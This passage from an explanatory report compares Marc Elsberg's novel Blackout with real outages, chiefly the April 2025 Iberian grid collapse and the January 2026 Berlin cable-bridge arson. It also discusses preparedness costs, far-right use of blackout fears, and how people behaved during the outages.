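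These examples show that governments can act on a shared problem, but they are poor models for the grid. In both cases regulators could identify harmful substances and restrict them, whereas a blackout has many possible causes and everyone wants to keep electricity. Krieger-Lamina offered the Austrian Parliament a closer parallel in the year 2000 problem. Programmers spent years correcting computers that might have misread the new date, almost nothing went wrong, and many people concluded that the work had been unnecessary. He believed that the work had prevented failures, and that a decade of attention to blackouts had similarly left Austria much better prepared.

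Other people in the same discussions made demands that a minister could act on. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, suggested making energy companies liable for damage from tampering, as Steinke reported. Kipker noted that German law counted a supplier as critical only if it served about 500,000 people, and wanted stricter rules that would cover smaller ones. Christiner wanted to know years in advance where wind and solar parks would stand, so that APG could build the lines in time. Elsberg's interviews contain nothing as specific, though he may have gone into more detail in his talks to officials.

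Feldbach, a town of about 14,000 people in southeastern Austria, shows what such measures can involve. Its mayor, Josef Ober, also chairs a regional water association. In 2013 he realized that three days without pumps in a heat wave would be disastrous, and by 2021 the association had emergency power for its entire network, which supplies 100,000 people. The town also set up emergency power for its sewage plant, fire stations and 13 centers where residents can get help. It stores 60,000 liters of diesel, which the police, the fire service and the Red Cross can use.

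Ober told the symposium that the town had spent a total of 300,000 euros, or about 21 euros per resident. Testing proved essential, because a contractor had left a neutral wire unconnected at one site and the trial run caused 10,000 euros' worth of damage. He warned that nobody could start installing such equipment once the power was out. A household in Feldbach can probably manage with less bottled water than one in a town whose pumps have no backup, so the town's spending partly replaces the household stockpiling that Elsberg recommends.

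### When a small probability is enough

An unlikely event can justify preparation if the damage would be large and the precaution is cheap. The usual test is whether the probability of the event times the damage exceeds the cost of the precaution.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-day blackout across Austria would cost 900 million euros and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then 9 million euros a year, or about one euro for each of Austria's nine million people. Feldbach's spending of 21 euros per resident, spread over twenty years, also comes to about one euro a year. It would only just pay for itself even if the equipment prevented the whole loss, which it could not do because the town's generators do not keep its factories running.

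A convincing case for such spending therefore has to include longer outages, deaths and damage to health, or a higher probability of a blackout. Ober's worry about three days without water is an argument of this kind. Such arguments lack reliable figures, however, because Krieger-Lamina considered it unserious to claim to know what would happen on the fifth day of a blackout.

Saurugg tries to avoid the difficulty with his "turkey illusion" by asking only whether people would be prepared. He is right that a quiet past does not guarantee a quiet future. But without an estimate of probability, the same question would justify preparing for every imaginable disaster, and it does not help people decide whether to store water for three days or fifty.

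This problem mostly doesn't apply to household reserves. A family will eventually use the food and water, which would also help in a flood or a quarantine, so stocking them costs little even if there is never a blackout. Backup power for a water network costs more and has fewer other uses, so a town council has to weigh it against other spending.

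## How the warnings compare with events from 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and reduced its gas deliveries, many Germans feared that their electricity would fail the following winter. Demand for emergency generators rose sharply, a new crisis-preparation magazine called *Blackout* appeared, and breakfast television presented checklists for households. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, ordered stress tests and called a blackout unlikely, but wanted to keep nuclear plants in reserve. That autumn the government postponed Germany's exit from nuclear power until April 2023.

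Much of this worry concerned a shortage, which Elsberg had distinguished from a blackout that April. Berit Erlach explains in APuZ why a shortage need not lead to a blackout. Grid operators normally know of a shortage at least 24 hours ahead. They would first disconnect a few large factories and then, if necessary, cut off one area after another for fixed periods. The winter passed without a blackout, but the fear of one remained useful to political campaigners.

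### Blackout fears in German politics

German blackout warnings go back to the 1970s, as Haas and Häfner show in their history of the subject, *Von „Energielücke“ bis „Zappelstrom“* ("From 'Energy Gap' to 'Jittery Power'"). In 1975 Hans Filbinger, premier of Baden-Württemberg, predicted that the lights would go out by 1980 unless his state got a nuclear plant at Wyhl. The plant was never built, and the predicted blackouts did not happen. Once wind and solar power began to compete with the older plants, opponents warned instead that building more renewables would bring the grid down. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn repeatedly claimed that the renewable share of German electricity could not stay above 50 percent. It reached 52 percent in the first half of 2023, and the grid had become more stable.

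Haas and Häfner also counted articles about blackouts on the website of *Deutschland-Kurier*, a free newspaper close to the far-right party AfD. They found eight in 2021, 36 in 2022 and about 60 in 2023, so the number kept rising after the energy crisis had eased. Supporters of nuclear power had earlier used blackout warnings to win a decision about energy policy, but recent ones often describe the end of civilization. In 2019 a lobby group for lignite mining told readers of a family magazine that a large blackout would be a catastrophe on the scale of a civil war, with looting and many deaths.

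Genner and Spissinger studied the same politics through fieldwork among right-wing groups and "preppers", people who stockpile in case society collapses. They found recurring claims that the shift to renewable energy must end in a blackout and that a blackout would mean something like civil war. The AfD uses these claims to argue against climate policy, sanctions on Russia and immigration. Genner and Spissinger think that because a blackout looks like a purely technical problem, the party can use it to present radical positions as sober and responsible. In their view, calling this scaremongering misses how it works.

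Haas and Häfner do not mention Elsberg. Genner and Spissinger say the subtitle of his novel, "Tomorrow is too late", could also be a political slogan, but they do not accuse him of anything. Their criticism concerns the wider debate, and much of it does not apply to him, because hackers cause the blackout in his novel and he describes himself as a supporter of technology.

They also distinguish two reasons for keeping supplies. The BBK asks households to prepare so that emergency services can concentrate on people who need them more. People on the far right stock up because they believe the state will abandon its citizens. Elsberg refers his audiences to the official advice, which aligns him with the BBK. However, Genner and Spissinger also argue that equating a blackout with civil war makes people forget that they might get through it together. This objection applies to Elsberg's novel,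 because the looting and riots in its later chapters encourage that association.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission grid operators that succeeded UCTE, called it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than twenty years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, including the Spanish and Portuguese operators, investigated the blackout. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the outage had not affected, led the panel. It presented its findings in March 2026 in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*.

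The big failures of 2003 and 2006 spread through overloaded lines. The blackout in Spain was the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

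The voltage had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations successfully, but their measures also lightened the load on the lines, so the voltage rose. They had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low, and staff had to switch these back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The rest took less than half a minute:

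| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, less than a tenth of Spain's consumption at the time. A grid can normally withstand a loss of that size. But the generators that shut down had also been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

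Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when consumption exceeds generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which makes high voltage worse. This weakens a reassurance Austrians heard in 2022, when Christiner of APG pointed out that the automatic defenses against falling frequency had held in every recent crisis. ENTSO-E now recommends redesigning such defenses to handle fast voltage changes as well.

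The findings give opponents of renewable energy some support, because Spanish wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive power and output and so did not respond when the voltage rose. Conventional plants also failed to control the voltage. The rules required them to meet their reactive power targets only 75 percent of the time and set no financial penalty, and some plants did not meet even that standard. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room before protective devices disconnected the generators. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, blamed voltage control and not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel's account supports him, because the technology to make solar and wind plants respond to voltage already exists,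 but Spain had not required the plants to use it.

Recovery went roughly as the Austrian engineers had predicted. Operators restored the first line from France after eleven minutes and used hydroelectric stations to rebuild the grid from within. Most places had electricity after about ten hours. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Both times were within the range that Christiner's staff had achieved on their simulator.

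In the meantime, trains stopped and rescuers had to free some 35,000 passengers. Phone networks and card payments failed, and people rushed to buy water, batteries and radios. Hospitals kept working on generators. Spain's nuclear reactors shut down automatically and their backup generators kept them cool, whereas in the novel the backup cooling fails. The outage may have killed at least eight people, including three members of one family who apparently inhaled exhaust fumes from a generator in their home.

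### Berlin, January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in southwestern Berlin. More than 45,000 households and 2,000 businesses lost power for over four and a half days in winter weather. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility online, and the city's government, the Senat von Berlin, called the attack left-wing terrorism in *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026). In September 2025, saboteurs had damaged two pylons in the southeast of the city, leaving about 50,000 people without power for two and a half days.

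Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt nach dem Anschlag* (2026) describes the January outage as the largest such event in Berlin for decades, by area and by number of people affected. Newspapers and politicians often called it a blackout, but it did not meet Elsberg's definition because most of Berlin still had power and could help. Erlach uses the same test.

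Inside the area, though, the failures were much like those the Bundestag's researchers and the novel had described. Heating, elevators, traffic lights and card payments stopped working. All 86 mobile phone masts serving the area failed. Supermarkets closed and had to move their food into refrigerated trucks or throw it away. Some residents sat in the dark even during the day because they could not raise their electric shutters. Running water failed only in some tall buildings that needed their own pumps. Ambulance crews had more calls than usual and had to find patients in buildings with unlit stairwells and doorbells that didn't work. When a deputy asked how many people had died because of the outage, the Berlin Senate replied that it had no data.

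The authorities opened a town hall as a warming center, and relief organizations set up shelters in sports halls. But the city did not declare a major incident until Sunday afternoon. The declaration allowed it to coordinate the response centrally and call in the army. North Rhine-Westphalia, a state on the other side of the country, had to lend five generators. OSW (2026), a Polish institute that studies German politics, recorded criticism of the slow response and the shortage of generators. A man in a shelter confronted the mayor, asking, "What is going on in this city?" (DW, *Berlin blackouts cast light on infrastructure in Germany*, 2026).

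OSW also thought the crisis had helped the AfD, the only party it credited with organizing aid for residents. Genner and Spissinger had described how the party uses the prospect of a blackout to accuse the state of abandoning its citizens. In Berlin, the party could point to an actual outage to support that accusation and present itself as an alternative to the state by helping residents.

### A field study of the response

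Researchers at the Free University of Berlin went into the district while the power was still off. Bock, Dittmer and Windsheimer-Kolla (2026) write in *Civil society action and operational disaster management* that they wanted to record what people did and felt before memory and later debate reshaped their accounts. Between Monday and Wednesday they visited nine aid centers without notice. Four were closed, although public lists still included them. At the other five they interviewed members of a church congregation, a cultural center, a day center for people with mental illness, a political party's local branch and an emergency shelter. They also followed news coverage and observed places such as train stations and supermarkets.

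Most centers had opened on the first or second day, without anyone in government asking them to. They offered warm rooms, hot drinks, internet access and sockets for charging phones. Because schools had closed, teenagers helped run some of the centers. Several centers received so much donated food that they had to refuse more. Neighbors who had hardly spoken before got to know each other, and some reportedly became friends. Volunteers complained mainly about poor communication from the district, which confirmed their registration by email but rarely told them how many people to expect or asked what they needed.

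Bock and colleagues then applied a scheme that disaster researchers have used since the 1970s. It sorts the groups active in a disaster by whether their structures and tasks are old or new. When existing groups leave serious gaps, people form new ones, as they did after the floods in western Germany in 2021. The researchers found no such new groups in Berlin, where churches, sports clubs and shops had taken on new tasks using the members and rooms they already had. They concluded that existing organizations had been able to meet the population's needs.

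Five interviews are weak evidence for that conclusion. The team spoke mostly to people who were giving help, and people who could not reach a center had little chance of being included in the study. Most of the centers were also just outside the blackout area, and the volunteers had working phones and, in most cases, heated homes. The researchers later surveyed residents, which may show whether people who stayed at home had unmet needs.

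### Looting and mutual help

In August 2026 Elsberg won the Austrian crime fiction prize. Heute's *"Blackout"-Star Marc Elsberg räumt jetzt ab* (2026) announced the ceremony for 18 October in the Carinthian resort of Velden. He said it was strange how often reality copied his books afterwards, and that this showed less foresight on his part than that the scenarios had never been far-fetched. He would rather be wrong more often, he added, but there was probably no prize for that. The statement, which APA-OTS published as *Der Österreichische Krimipreis 2026 geht an Marc Elsberg!* (2026), mentions no particular event. The two outages show how far the remark holds for *Blackout*:

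| | The novel | Spain and Portugal | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hackers manipulate meters and power stations | Poor control of voltage | Arson on a cable bridge |
| Area | Nearly all of Europe | Two countries | Part of one city |
| Duration | About two weeks | About 10 hours in most places | Over four and a half days |
| Behavior | Hoarding, then looting and riots | Rush for supplies, some fear, a festive mood in places | Mutual help, some fear |

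The events have resembled the consequences Elsberg warned about much more closely than the cause, a cyberattack. Investigators in Spain explained the collapse without attributing it to an attack. The Berlin outage was deliberate, but the attackers did not need a computer to cause it.

The Spanish collapse was even faster than the one in the novel, but it barely spread beyond the Pyrenees. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records that a small part of southwestern France lost power very briefly and that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Elsberg's warning about connected systems applies only partly here, because protective devices cut the connections in time and the same lines then helped restore power in Spain.

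Physical damage prolongs an outage. Engineers restored power to two countries in less than a day, but took more than four days to reconnect part of Berlin because the fire had destroyed the cables. Arsonists would have to strike in a great many places to keep a whole continent dark for two weeks in this way.

The evidence on how people behaved is less clear. Bock and colleagues report that residents helped each other a lot, but that some feared for their possessions or felt uneasy when neighbors walked past with flashlights. They do not discuss looting, so their study cannot rule it out. The police had also sent more officers into the dark streets, which may have deterred thieves.

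Disorder broke out in some earlier blackouts but not in others. When New York lost power for 25 hours in July 1977, people looted shops and set fires. When the city lost power again in August 2003, restaurants gave away their food and neighbors held street parties. Haas and Häfner use the 2003 blackout to question the link between blackouts and civil war. New Yorkers reacted so differently to the two outages that the loss of power alone cannot explain either reaction.

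Haas and Häfner also cite a survey in three Berlin districts, in which about 87 percent of respondents said they would tend to share scarce goods such as water or batteries with strangers. The researchers who conducted it cautioned that people like to give answers that sound good. Steglitz-Zehlendorf had initiated the survey years before it lost power. The refused food donations suggest that at least some respondents meant what they said.

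Neither outage shows what would happen in a continent-wide failure lasting weeks. In Spain, the power came back before most households had run out of anything. In Berlin, people could take a bus to a heated café, stay with friends or move to a hotel at public expense, and help arrived from places that still had electricity. Elsberg's characters lose all of these options. No modern European country has experienced such conditions, so both the looting in his novel and the more hopeful expectation of the Bundestag's researchers remain guesses.

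### Preparedness after Berlin

The arson renewed a debate about which parts of the grid deserve protection. Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, BAKS (2026), called the Berlin power line inadequately secured and noted that critical infrastructure is a frequent target of hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. The 45,000 affected households in Berlin probably held around 90,000 people. An outage at a small-town utility could leave as many people without power, yet the utility would fall far below the 500,000-person threshold for critical suppliers that Kipker had criticized.

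Digital attacks remain a concern, although they played no part in either outage. Erlach cites a December 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that left several hundred thousand people without power for several hours. Erlach also notes that hackers might reach large numbers of solar installations through the manufacturers of their inverters, the devices that feed solar power into the grid. Switching off many installations at once could destabilize the grid, much as the attackers in Elsberg's novel do with electricity meters.

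In June 2026 an expert commission called on everyone with a role in a Berlin crisis to be able, by 2029, to run their core functions for ten days without outside help (Expertenkommission, 2026). The BBK now advises households to prepare for the same length of time, which is about twice as long as the January outage. Of the five working aid centers that Bock and colleagues visited, only the official emergency shelter could have operated in the same way without grid power.
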